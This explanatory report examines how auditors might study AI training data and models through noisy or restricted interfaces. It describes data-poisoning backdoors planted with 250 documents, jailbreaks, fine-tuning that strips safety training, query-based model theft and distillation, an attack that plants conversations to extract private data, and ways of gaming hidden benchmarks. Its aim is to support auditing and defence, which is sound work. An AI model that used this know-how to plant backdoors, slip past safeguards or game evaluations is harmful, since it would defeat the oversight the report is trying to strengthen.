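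The courts neither protected nor overturned the decision to add noise. Federal judges rule on a policy only when someone with a concrete injury sues at the right time, and neither group of plaintiffs met that test. Opponents of the ban may have a similar problem, since they would have to show how they were injured by the absence of tables that the Bureau has not yet designed. For now the ban depends on the Secretary's consent, as the noise did, and a later Secretary could lift it with another order.

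## What could an auditor learn from a noisy interface to training data?

The June 2026 order forbids noise only in the statistics of two federal agencies, so an AI developer can still use noise, for example to let auditors study training data that the developer does not want to hand over. In 2020, Facebook gave academic researchers a data set with noise added. A developer could go further and answer the auditors' own questions, one at a time.

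### How the interface would work

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 260 million documents, and an auditor wants to know how many of them contain a certain phrase. A noisy interface could handle the request in five steps:

1. The auditor submits the phrase, or a rule for sorting documents, such as "written in Welsh".
2. The system counts the matching documents, but limits how much any one contributor can add to the total.
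3. It adds random noise in proportion to that limit.
4. It charges the answer to a privacy-loss budget that covers everything the developer has released to any auditor.
5. It returns the noisy count with a margin of error, or refuses if the budget has run out.

The amount of noise depends on what the guarantee protects, which is called the privacy unit. If the unit is one document, each document can change a count by at most 1. With an epsilon of 0.1, the Laplace mechanism then adds noise with a scale of 1/0.1, or 10. The average size of the error is also 10, and about 19 answers out of 20 will be within 30 of the true count.

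### Finding 250 planted documents

An error of 30 hardly matters in a collection of 260 million documents, unless the auditor is looking for something rare. Planted documents are a good test of a noisy interface, because a few hundred can be enough to do harm.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many documents an attacker would need to plant to give a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish when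 prompted with the trigger but behaved normally otherwise.

Planting 100 documents failed, but planting 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of those tokens.

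The study's largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour. In a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data.

If the auditor knows the trigger and it appears nowhere else in the data, the auditor can easily detect the documents through the interface. The true count is 250, and the published answer will usually be between 220 and 280. An auditor who flags any answer above 125 would be wrong less than once in 500,000 tries, whether or not the documents are there.

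Knowing the trigger is the hard part, since an attacker can choose any phrase. The auditor could instead ask how many documents contain a long stretch of gibberish, which doesn't require guessing the trigger. But many ordinary web pages contain garbled text too. If 40,000 of them match, a count of 40,250 looks no more suspicious than 40,000, even without noise.

### Protecting authors instead of documents

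A guarantee for single documents does little for a person who wrote, or appears in, many of them. Someone with 1,000 documents in the collection has a combined epsilon of up to 100, which offers practically no protection. The same problem affects a text that many websites have copied. A developer concerned about privacy might therefore want the guarantee to cover all of an author's documents together.

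If an author can have up to 1,000 documents, one author can change a count by 1,000. The scale of the noise then rises to 1,000/0.1, or 10,000, which is too large for an auditor to detect the 250 planted documents. The answer will be above zero 51 percent of the time if the documents are present and 50 percent of the time if they are not.

The developer could reduce the noise by counting each author once, however many matching documents they have. Whether this helps depends on how the attacker published the documents, as the table shows.

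| Privacy unit | Most that one unit can add | Noise scale | Count before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 1 | 10 | 250 |
| One author, up to 1,000 documents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 250 |
| One author, counted once (attacker used 1 account) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| One author, counted once (attacker used 250 accounts) | 1 | 10 | 250 |

The interface would catch an attacker who opened 250 accounts but miss one who posted everything under a single name, which takes less effort. An attacker with 25 accounts and ten documents on each would produce a count of 25 against noise with a scale of 10. Counting up to ten documents per author would raise the count to 250 but also raise the noise scale to 100, so the attack would be no easier to detect.

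A better-designed test can't avoid this limit, because the privacy guarantee covers an attacker's documents as well as everyone else's. With an epsilon of 0.1, one author's documents can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. A test that gives a false alarm on 5 percent of clean collections can therefore detect a single author's planted documents at most 5.5 percent of the time.

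Protecting authors also requires knowing who they are, and many web pages don't name an author. The developer could treat each website as one author, but then a platform with millions of writers would count as a single author. Limiting each author's contribution also distorts the totals. A newspaper with two million articles in the collection would add only 1,000 to any count.

Of these units, only the document gives the auditor a dependable answer about planted documents. A developer could use it for a few auditors under confidentiality agreements and a stricter unit for anything it publishes.

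### Ten thousand questions

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might ask about 10,000 suspicious phrases. If each answer has an epsilon of 0.1, the total epsilon is 1,000 and the privacy guarantee is worthless. If all the answers share a total epsilon of 0.1, each gets 0.00001, and with one document as the privacy unit, the noise in each answer has a scale of 100,000.

Gaussian noise would do better, since its standard deviation would rise from 10 for one question to only about 1,000 for 10,000 questions, but that is still too much noise to find 250 documents.

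A larger budget would help. The Census Bureau measured its 2020 budget in rho (ρ), and a single count needs noise with a variance of 1/(2ρ). A full table needs twice that variance, because changing one record alters two cells in a table but only one number in a single count. With a total rho of 2, the noise in each of the 10,000 counts would have a standard deviation of 50. An auditor who followed up every answer above 175 would get two or three false alarms and have about a 7 percent chance of missing the planted documents. This budget is smaller than the one the Bureau used for its redistricting tables about people.

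If none of the 10,000 phrases normally occurs in the data, the auditor can search even more efficiently by first asking how many documents contain any of them. If the answer is near 250, the auditor splits the list in half and asks about one half, then keeps splitting whichever half contains the trigger. This takes at most 15 questions. With a total epsilon of 1, each answer has noise with a scale of 15, and the search would go wrong about once in 500 audits. The method fails if the list includes common phrases, because their ordinary uses would far outnumber the planted ones.

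The budget may also have to last for years, so an auditor who uses it on routine checks may have none left when a new suspicion arises.

### Other questions for the interface

An auditor could most easily learn how many documents come from each language and source. If 5 percent of the documents are in French, the true count is 13 million, and even an average error of 10,000 is less than a tenth of a percent. Welsh might account for only 26,000 documents, so noise with a scale of 10,000 would make that count nearly useless, though noise with a scale of 10 would not matter.

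Noise would not hide the developer's trade secrets, so the developer may still refuse such questions to protect them. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), an account of AI lawsuits by the law firm Debevoise, reports that a court let OpenAI keep the size and technical specifications of one data set under seal because the company considered them proprietary.

To count documents containing hazardous material, such as detailed laboratory methods for working with dangerous viruses, the auditor would need a classifier, a program that sorts documents by content. The classifier's mistakes are likely to affect the count more than the noise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, it would add about 26,000 false matches. The interface's margin of error covers only the noise, so a narrow margin could give the auditor false confidence in the count.

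Personal data raises the same problem, but an auditor can still learn from comparisons. If a developer claims that its filter removed 90 percent of the documents containing medical records, the auditor can request the count before and after filtering. If the claim is true, the count should fall sharply, as long as the classifier makes similar mistakes both times.

An auditor could also check whether test questions have leaked into the training data by asking how many documents contain a sentence from any of them. Copies on hundreds of websites would show up clearly, but the noise would hide a single page that reproduced the entire test, because that page would add only 1 to the count. One such page might be enough to spoil the test. The auditor would have to reveal the questions to whoever runs the interface.

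### Did the developer use this book?

Differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one unit is in the data. If the unit is a book, its author cannot use the interface to find out whether the developer trained on it. With an epsilon of 0.1, an author who starts with even odds can be at most 52.5 percent sure after one answer. The same limit applies to a patient who wants to know whether their medical record is in the data.

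This gap is serious because individuals have good reasons to ask. Raising epsilon until the answer becomes reliable would remove the protection. Dividing the book into hundreds of separately protected documents would also remove it, because the interface could then count them as easily as the planted ones.

A publisher with a large catalogue would learn more. If it asked how many of its 10,000 books are in the data, an answer of 7,000, give or take 30, would be quite informative, but the publisher would not learn which 7,000. In a copyright suit where damages depend on the number of works, the court will eventually want a list of the books.

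### What outsiders can use already

Outsiders can already study some AI data in other ways. The table compares these methods with a noisy interface that protects single documents, for an auditor who knows the trigger phrase.

| Form of access | What the outsider receives | Would it reveal 250 planted documents? | Would it show whether one book is present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy interface | Approximate counts | Yes | No, if the book is one document |
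| Exact search of open data | Exact counts and the documents | Yes | Yes |
| Court-supervised inspection | Searches of the real data under restrictions | Yes, if the search tools work | Yes |
| Summaries like Clio's | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU training-data summary | General descriptions of sources | No | Only if a named source is known to contain it |

### Exact search of open data

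Some developers and research groups publish their training data, so anyone can search it without a privacy budget. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that covers 5 trillion tokens. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can count them by finding only the first and the last. On RedPajama, an open data set, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase.

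The index takes up 7 bytes per token, so the 260 billion tokens in the planted-documents example would need about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extends exact search to internet-scale collections with a different kind of index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Allen Institute for AI tool of the same name that traces a model's output back to matching passages in trillions of tokens of training data.

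Exact matching works less well when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. An attacker could likewise vary the wording of planted documents, though the trigger has to stay recognisable to the model.

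Exact search is better for an auditor than noisy counts because it lets the auditor read 250 documents as well as count them. But anyone can also use it to look up a named person, and it doesn't help with a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### Inspection under a court's supervision

Copyright suits have let outsiders inspect secret training data. *Discovery of training data in AI litigation*, an article by the law firm Sterne Kessler, identifies the September 2024 rules in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as among the first written for such inspections. Parties to other cases borrowed them. Most such rules resemble the ones lawyers already used to inspect confidential source code.

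The authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* agreed with the company in February 2025 on a procedure for inspecting its training data. Under the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts work in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. They sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave phones and cameras outside. They may use search software and take notes, but may not copy the data into their notes. Anthropic may watch for unauthorised copying, but only from outside the room.

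An inspector must request a printout to take anything away, and Anthropic supplies it electronically. Anthropic has five business days to produce it or object, for example because the request is excessive. If the two sides can't agree, the inspectors can ask the judge to decide. An inspector who found planted documents could therefore read them and obtain copies as evidence, neither of which a noisy count would allow.

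The dispute between news publishers and OpenAI shows how difficult it can be to search training data. In a joint letter to the court in November 2024, the two sides gave conflicting accounts of the first weeks of the inspection. The publishers had spent 27 person-days on it and had found millions of their works, but they complained of repeated breakdowns and did not know how many more works there were. OpenAI replied that it had organised hundreds of terabytes of text for them and built the computing system they needed. It blamed the breakdowns on badly constructed searches.

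Later that month, the two sides argued over lost search results. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. OpenAI maintains that no data were lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

The dispute escalated in July 2026, when the news plaintiffs moved for sanctions. OpenAI had told the court in 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching the training data. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was untrue and that the company hid its ability to search for two years. They cite an OpenAI employee's second deposition in April 2026, but the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from O'Brien and Noveck (2026), who reported the motion in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction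 OpenAI*. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge told both sides to propose a schedule for further briefs.

The larger case was also undecided in early November. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers claiming rights to 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on whether training on those works was fair use.

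The court also made OpenAI provide 20 million of its users' ChatGPT conversations, after removing personal details. The publishers complain that OpenAI removed so much that the records became unusable. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

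### Summaries of conversations

Anthropic gives researchers much less than a court can demand. Its system Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises what people do with its Claude models. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without revealing who they are. The system coarsens and suppresses data but adds no noise. Claude answers a set of questions about each conversation, and the system groups similar answers. Claude then describes each group, and the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.

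In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with the AI auditor METR. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations but saw only summaries of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations. The researchers were free to publish unflattering results, though Anthropic could review the material for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It altered or removed less than 5 percent of the conversation groups in each study.

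The pilot exposed a weakness that a noisy interface would share. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and researchers who can't read the conversations will struggle to notice. For example, if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will report one even where there is none. The three groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude's users. Anthropic dropped one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

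Here too, readers can sometimes work out a suppressed figure from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent of users showed low frustration and 29 percent showed medium. The system withholds the last category, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

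Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from the pilot. In two weeks, they failed to identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The team attacked its own copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to make the summaries repeat another user's private details. The targets were artificial medical conversations, and the team already knew a little about each supposed user. The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when to plant the conversations and few would survive the random sampling. The team replies that a malicious researcher, or someone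 who knows one, might have better information.

The 65 percent figure shows what can happen once planted conversations reach the system, but not how often an attacker could get them there. It is still a good reason to prefer a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what attackers will do. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It is probably the closest existing system to a noisy training-data interface. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, explains that Urania adds noise to the keyword counts in each group and describes the group by its most common keywords. Urania also adds noise to the size of each group.

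Google has used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (November 2026) studied what people ask Google's image generator, Nano Banana, to do. The researchers could not view individual images or conversations. The paper also reports that evaluators had preferred some of Urania's summaries to those made without privacy protection, so the noise need not ruin a broad description.

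Neither system would be much use for finding planted documents. If a developer applied Clio's method to a random sample of 250,000 documents out of 260 million, the sample would have only about a one in five chance of containing any of the 250 planted documents.

### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to provide transparency and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The Commission issued a template in July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

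The template is a six-page form. Providers describe the model and the kinds of data it learned from, then list their sources, including public and private data sets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. A final section covers how they respected copyright restrictions and removed illegal content. The form coarsens this information, so an auditor could learn from it that a provider had used web pages without learning anything about a particular 250 of them.

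*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several of them had released updated models since the template appeared. The requirement had applied for five months by then, but the EU could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to publish.

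## What could an auditor learn from a restricted interface to a model?

Planted documents do harm only through the model that learns from them, so an auditor who cannot search the training data can look for a backdoor in the model instead. How much the auditor finds depends on the interface, which may return only text or may let the auditor retrain the model and study its internal states.

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager divided the kinds of access to a model into five groups: sampling from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and studying related material such as training data or earlier versions. They checked which kinds had been used in 66 AI safety papers, and interviewed 12 researchers. Almost all the papers used text sampled from a model, while research into how models work internally needed by far the deepest access. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at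 the time, but the researchers thought evaluations would eventually have to go beyond observing behaviour.

### Text and token probabilities

With the most basic access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. This is enough to test whether a model can do a task, whether it refuses a dangerous request and whether a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training) works on it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that this method works for a model of any design and that it shows how the system behaves in practice. But an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so one who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may sample for weeks and find nothing.

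Even if the interface returns only plain text, an outsider can train another model on the answers, and an auditor who finds a working jailbreak could leak it.

If the interface also returns the probability of each possible next token, the auditor can measure a tendency without waiting for it to appear in a sample. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question once in 10,000 times. Sampling would take thousands of attempts to reveal this, but one request could show the probability of 0.0001, as long as the interface reports that token. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest token probabilities as a partial remedy when evaluators are short of time. Token probabilities help less if the behaviour can take many forms. A model could word a harmful plan in countless ways, and the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

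Token probabilities also reveal more about the model's design than text does, which matters for copying.

### Reasoning text and versions without safeguards

Developers often hide a model's raw written reasoning from customers. An auditor can use this reasoning to help tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing or holding back. It may also show dangerous plans that don't appear in the answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them, so the reasoning is only a clue. Raw reasoning is also especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model, because it shows the steps as well as the result.

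Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate classifiers that block certain prompts and answers. If an auditor asks about a dangerous virus and gets a refusal, the auditor can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or the safeguards prevented it from answering. To test this, the auditor needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the refusal training, with the classifiers turned off. Comparing this version with the normal one also shows how much the safeguards achieve. But the auditor then has a working model that will help with almost anything, so this access can be riskier than access to token probabilities, even though the auditor still sees only text.

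### Fine-tuning, activations and weights

By fine-tuning a model, an auditor can learn what a little more training could bring out. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can repeat this learns what someone who stole the model, or a customer with fine-tuning access, could get from it. However, a model that does something dangerous after fine-tuning may have learned it from the auditor's examples. The examples are also sensitive, because others could use them to remove the safeguards.

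An auditor who can read a model's activations (its internal states) can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the model represents a statement as true or false. If the interface also lets the auditor change activations, they can test whether an internal state causes a behaviour. Changing activations can also bring out a hidden failure even if nobody knows which prompt would trigger it, so it is a more promising way to look for backdoors than sampling text.

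An interface could run a probe without showing the auditor the activations. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much this would hide, and one thought it would inevitably reveal much of the model's architecture. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of activations and weights might let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, although a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

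An auditor with a full copy of the weights can use any technique, take as many samples as its computers allow and keep its tests secret from the developer, but the copy could be stolen. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. Giving the auditor a copy therefore adds a great deal of risk and few new kinds of test, provided that someone can build a sufficiently flexible interface, which Casper and colleagues considered an unsolved problem.

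### Access Levels and the Access–Risk Matrix

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

- **AL1** gives black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
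- **AL2** adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the developer's own tests. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access to a closed model. They also warned that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through a black-box interface even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

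Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the same three levels but sorted some kinds of access differently in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

| What the auditor receives | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | AL1 | AL1 |
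| Token probabilities | AL2 | AL2 |
| Raw reasoning text | AL1 | AL2 |
| Versions without safeguards | AL1 | Not listed separately |
| Fine-tuning | AL2, or AL3 if the auditor also sets the training objective | AL2 |
| Internal activations | AL3 | AL2 for some, AL3 for all |
| Full weights | Not listed separately | AL3 |

So a developer that promises "AL1" may or may not mean to include raw reasoning. The label "black-box" is also a poor guide to risk, because Charnock and colleagues' AL1 includes a model without safeguards.

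The main product of the RUSI report is an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix. A dash means Hurel and colleagues marked the risk as not applicable.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
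|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

In the matrix, permission to change the model's internals, including fine-tuning, ranks as the riskiest type of access overall. The matrix is useful because it separates risks that need different precautions. For example, keeping the weights on the developer's servers helps prevent theft but doesn't stop an auditor from leaking a jailbreak.

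The ratings are judgements based on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". The matrix gives one set of ratings for all queries, although plain text, token probabilities and raw reasoning expose quite different things. It also rates only risks, so a developer that used it without considering what evidence each type of access provides would find many reasons to refuse a request but none to grant it.

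### What a query limit costs

A developer can also restrict an interface by limiting the number of queries. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously in one answer out of 10,000, at random. The chance that n answers will all be harmless is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 answers. If the developer allows only 3,000, the chance falls to 26 percent. An auditor who finds nothing in those 3,000 answers can be 95 percent confident only that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 1,000 answers. On a service that gives a billion answers a day, that would still allow up to a million dangerous ones.

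An auditor can easily collect 30,000 answers to short questions, but may not be able to afford that many runs of a task that takes a model hours, even without a limit. The calculation also assumes that the auditor is asking the right sort of question. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger, more samples of ordinary conversation won't reveal it.

### What noise costs

Now suppose that the interface hides the text of the model's answers and reports only whether each one was dangerous. It flips 5 percent of these results at random to protect the model. The auditor knows the flip rate but not which results were flipped.

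If the model is never dangerous, 5 percent of the results will still be "yes". If it is dangerous once in 10,000 answers, the expected share is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.05009

The auditor therefore has to detect a rise of 0.00009. Over n results, the share of "yes" varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n) ≈ 0.218 ÷ √n

In a one-sided 5 percent test, the auditor raises the alarm if the share is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0.05, which happens by chance for 5 percent of safe models. The auditor has even odds of detecting the dangerous model when the expected rise exactly equals this margin:

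0.00009 = 1.645 × 0.218 ÷ √n

√n ≈ 3,984

n ≈ 16 million

A 95 percent chance of detection would take four times as many results, more than 63 million. That is over 2,000 times the number needed without noise.

The noise does little harm if the behaviour is common. If a model gives dangerous answers 30 percent of the time, about 32 percent of the noisy results will be "yes", and the auditor can correct for the known flip rate. With 1,000 results, the noise raises the standard error of the estimate only from 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. But safety auditors are often looking for rare behaviours, and noise can overwhelm a small count, as it can in the census.

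The auditor could avoid most of the effect of the flips if the interface decided at random whether to flip an answer each time it was requested. Of 30,000 results, about 1,500 would be false alarms. Asking again about every "yes" would leave about 75 false alarms, and the auditor could keep repeating this and accept only answers that came back "yes" five times in a row. This would take about 31,600 requests in total, with roughly a 90 percent chance of finding a real case and a 1 percent chance of any false alarm. To prevent this, the interface has to remember whether it flipped each answer and give the same response to repeat requests.

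An unreliable automatic grader can do as much damage as deliberate noise. If it misjudges 5 percent of answers at random, the auditor faces the same 16 million results, unless the auditor can read the flagged answers and correct the mistakes. Hiding the text therefore removes an easy way to check the results.

### Why the census guarantee does not carry over

Differential privacy protects one record among many, but a model's weights are a single secret, with no other records to hide among.

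A developer could try to make the complete set of weights the privacy unit. The guarantee would then require the interface to return nearly the same results whichever model was behind it, which would conflict with the purpose of an audit, to tell one model from another. With a total epsilon of 0.1, the auditor could do little better than guess which model it was, as in the search for one author's planted documents.

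Raising epsilon makes the audit informative but leaves no meaningful guarantee. Flipping 5 percent of yes-or-no results gives an epsilon of ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.94, for each result, which adds up to about 88,000 for 30,000 results. That total gives no useful guarantee about the weights, even though the noise was enough to make the audit impractical.

Noise can still slow a copier down. Someone trying to measure a number inside the model can average many noisy answers, and doubling the noise quadruples the number of answers they need. With enough queries, though, they can measure it as precisely as they like. An auditor looking for one answer in 10,000 cannot tolerate the wrong answers that a copier could accept when imitating only the model's usual behaviour.

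Developers can train a model with differential privacy, but this protects the individual documents in the training data, not the weights that result.

### Copying a model by query

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that outsiders can learn exact facts about a model's weights from a commercial interface. In an attack similar to the reconstruction attack on census tables, they combined token probabilities from many queries and recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the exact width of that layer in versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, and estimated that recovering the whole layer from one version would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission, confirmed that the widths were correct and asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

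One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest. But OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response. The attack cost a tenth as much when a customer could both see token probabilities and adjust how likely the model was to choose particular tokens, so one suggested defence was to forbid using both features in the same query. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the model's scores. Enough noise would stop the attack, but it could make the model less useful.

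However, someone can copy a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It says they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named three more Chinese companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe the campaigns began no later than 2024 and also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok.

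The copiers particularly wanted raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September, describes an operation that manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that the company normally hides. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the reduction to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Restricting access in this way is closer to suppressing census data than to adding noise to it.

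These reports suggest how a developer could treat auditors differently from the public. The fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would have looked unremarkable, so limits on single accounts are a weak defence against copiers who can open thousands. An auditor is a known organisation, so the developer can count all its queries together. The 30,000 answers needed to find a one-in-10,000 behaviour are about a five-hundredth of the exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic described. A limit of, say, 100,000 queries would therefore allow the audit with exact answers and still rule out copying on that scale. The audit with noisy answers needs about as many queries as the copying campaigns did. The comparison is rough, because a long piece of reasoning is much more useful to a copier than a one-word answer, but it favours giving a few auditors exact answers within a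 limit.

The same argument applies to a model's raw reasoning text. A developer can hide it from customers to guard against copying and still show it to an auditor under contract. If the developer hides it from everyone, auditors lose some of their best evidence.

### Keeping an auditor's test secret

Noise is more useful when it protects the auditor's secrets from the developer. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and tells the developer the exact score of every model the developer submits. The developer submits 1,000 programs that answer at random, though each always gives the same answer to the same question. By luck, some score 52 percent and others 48. Without seeing any of the questions, the developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below half, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined program will get about 79 percent of the hidden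 questions right but only 50 percent of new ones, so the test is no longer a reliable measure of how well a model answers new questions.

Honest developers can unintentionally cause a milder form of this problem. If they adjust a model after every score and keep the changes that improve the score, they gradually fit the model to the quirks of one test, which statisticians call overfitting.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout to prevent it. A holdout is a set of test data that nobody uses for training. Their method, Thresholdout, also needs a set of similar questions that the developer is free to study, and works as follows:

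1. The developer submits a model, and the software scores it on both the open and the hidden questions.
2. If the two scores are close, the software confirms this and reveals nothing else about the hidden score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the software returns the hidden score with some random noise.

In the example, nearly all the random programs would score close to 50 percent on both sets. With a threshold of five percentage points and a large open set, the developer would almost always receive only a confirmation and could not tell which programs had been lucky.

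The method relies on differential privacy, whose guarantee fits here because each hidden question is one record among many. If no single question can affect the replies much, the developer cannot learn enough about particular questions to exploit them. The noise can also be small. With 1,000 questions and an epsilon of 0.1, Laplace noise changes a score by one percentage point on average. By comparison, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points from the random choice of questions.

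Bare confirmations reveal very little, so the software can give an enormous number of them. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of submissions it can handle grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as the number of submissions that overfit stays within a limit that grows with the square of the number of questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same team, covers the case where every query gets a noisy score. The number of hidden questions then has to grow with the square root of the number of scores, so 100 times as many scores require about ten times as many questions. Using a fresh test for each score would require 100 times as many questions.

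Coarse answers can also protect a test. Dwork and colleagues' second method returns only a yes or no, for example on whether a model reached a certain score. Ten such replies have at most 1,024 possible combinations, so they can multiply the risk of a misleading result by at most 1,024. If a fresh test would mislead the auditor one time in a million, the risk after ten replies is at most about one in 1,000.

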